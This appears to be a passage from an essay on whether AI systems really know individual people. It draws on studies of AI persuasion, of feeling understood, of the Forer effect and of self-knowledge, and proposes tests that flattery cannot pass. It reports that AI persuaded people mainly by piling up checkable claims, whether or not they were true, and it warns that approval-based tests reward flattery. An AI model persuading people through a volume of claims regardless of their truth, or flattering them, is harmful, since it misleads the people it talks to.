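If AI systems were better than people at changing people's minds, we might suspect that they also knew people better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The control was a conversation with an AI about an unrelated topic.

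AI systems moved people's ratings by about 14 points, compared with about 5 for members of the public and about 7 for professional fundraisers. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved ratings by about 8 points, although they had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. After they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, they reached nearly 10.

The AI does not seem to have been more persuasive because it knew the other person better. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of the usual 37 or so. Across groups of humans and versions of the AI, the average number of such claims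 closely predicted how persuasive they were. Whether the claims were true seemed to matter much less, and people mostly could not tell.

The AI's advantage also held on all ten topics and in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, so it did not depend much on who the other person was. Someone who knew Ruth well might need only one argument to persuade her, because he would know which one mattered to her, while a persuader who doesn't know can use many and hope that one works. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this as one explanation for why making more claims is more persuasive, but they say their data can't show whether it is correct.

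In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. Here too the researchers had told the AI what sort of information to use, in this case facts about what a donation achieves. It could give these without learning much about the donor.

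The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from about 13 points to 2 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, though by then the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on giving had disappeared too. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, so the study doesn't show whether an AI would do better than a sister or an old friend, whose persuasion might well depend more on knowing the person.

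### Feeling understood

After each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people how well their partner had understood them. People felt less understood by the slowed-down AI, by about 7 points out of 100, although it was the same kind of system with the same knowledge of people and differed only in that it could say less in each reply. A longer reply may respond to more of what someone has said, so the drop could partly reflect a real difference. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the feeling of being understood as a measure of what the other party knows.

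Another reason is that the feeling depends on who we think is replying. In 2025 Matan Rubin and colleagues reported nine studies in which more than 6,000 people described emotional situations and received sympathetic replies. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some people that a human had written theirs. These people rated the replies as more empathic and supportive than did people who knew an AI had written them. In a 2024 study by Yidan Yin and colleagues, AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, but the advantage shrank when people learned the reply came from an AI.

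In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, the label mattered mostly for replies that expressed shared feeling or care, where it seems relevant, so its effect may not reflect prejudice against machines. When a friend writes to Ruth, "It breaks my heart to think of you alone in that house," she is describing her own feelings as well as Ruth's situation. If Ruth finds out that a machine wrote the sentence, she has good reason to doubt that anyone's heart was breaking, but the description of her situation is as accurate as before. A single rating of empathy combines the writer's apparent feelings with the accuracy of the description, so we can't infer from it how much the writer knew about her.

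People can also feel understood by a text that wasn't written about them. In a study published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 of his students a personality test. A week later he gave them all the same description, which he had put together largely from a book on astrology, but told each student it was based on their own results. It contained sentences such as "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." The students rated how well it captured them from 0 to 5, and the average was about 4.3.

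Most of Forer's description was true of the students, as they thought. Their mistake was to think he must have learned it by studying them, when he could have said the same to anyone. If an AI tells Ruth that part of her is still angry and another part wishes she had called, she might find it remarkably perceptive. But it could safely say the same to almost anyone whose parent had died during a quarrel.

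### Would it fit anyone else?

We can test whether a description captures an individual by checking whether it fits her better than it fits other people. Park and colleagues did something similar for 200 of their participants, comparing each simulation with one that had no information about the person. The simulation based on demographic facts matched the uninformed one 75 percent of the time and the actual person only 61 percent of the time, so its answers were mostly generic. The simulation based on the interview and survey matched the person 73 percent of the time and the uninformed simulation 64 percent. It also matched the person more often than it matched a prediction from demographics, though only by about 4 percentage points. This is probably the best evidence described here that an AI system can know something about an individual beyond her type, though it covers only questionnaire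 answers.

A harder test would have an AI read the letters of five women whose mothers died after a quarrel, then write a page about each woman without repeating anything from the letters. A relative of each woman would try to pick out the page about her. If the relative can't, the AI has probably described only what such women have in common. A correct pick could still be luck, since the chance of guessing right is one in five. But if the relatives of a hundred women did much better than that, it would be hard to deny that the AI had learned something about each of them.

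Ruth may not always be the best judge of what she herself is like. In a 2010 study by the psychologist Simine Vazire, 165 people rated their own personalities, and friends and strangers rated them too. Vazire compared the ratings with the participants' results on tests of ability and behaviour. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and self-esteem, which others can't easily see. Their friends were better judges of how intelligent and creative they were, perhaps because it is hard for people to be objective about qualities they would like to have. For traits that show in company, such as talkativeness, even the strangers did about as well as anyone.

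If an AI tells Ruth that she is lonelier than she admits to her brother, her opinion of whether it is right should carry a lot of weight. If it tells her that she is less patient than she thinks, her brother may be a better judge than she is. It would be better still to have the AI predict what she will do in a situation that tests her patience, and then check whether she does it. A mind that understood us very well might say true things about us that we would reject. A test that relied only on our approval would count these against it, and would also reward flattery.

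The claims used to test whether an AI knows someone should be ones that would be false of most people. Saying that Ruth misses her mother proves very little, but saying that she laughs at the family's cruel jokes and cries at the bank would be impressive from anyone who had not already heard about it. Penelope's trick worked because almost nobody but Odysseus would have known what was wrong with her order to move the bed. We would also have to count the mistakes, because an AI that makes forty unlikely claims about Ruth will probably get one or two right, and she may remember only those.

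Specific claims could also test whether someone knows her reasons. Someone who knew that she refused to speak at the funeral because she would have had to either lie or hurt her father could predict that she would speak freely about her mother to a person who had never met the family. Someone who thought she was merely shy would predict the opposite. None of the studies described here tested whether a system knew a particular person's reasons, although the tests of belief and the simulations each cover part of what such a test would need.

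Nobody has shown that any of these systems knows what human experience is like, and none of the tests described here could show it. The tests all score choices, answers, texts or other people's reactions, and a system that felt nothing could in principle do perfectly on every one. Suppose an AI correctly wrote that Ruth felt relief first and shame some hours later, in the car, though she had told nobody. Its description would pass the test of fitting her and hardly anyone else, but it wouldn't show whether the AI had any idea how the relief or the shame felt.
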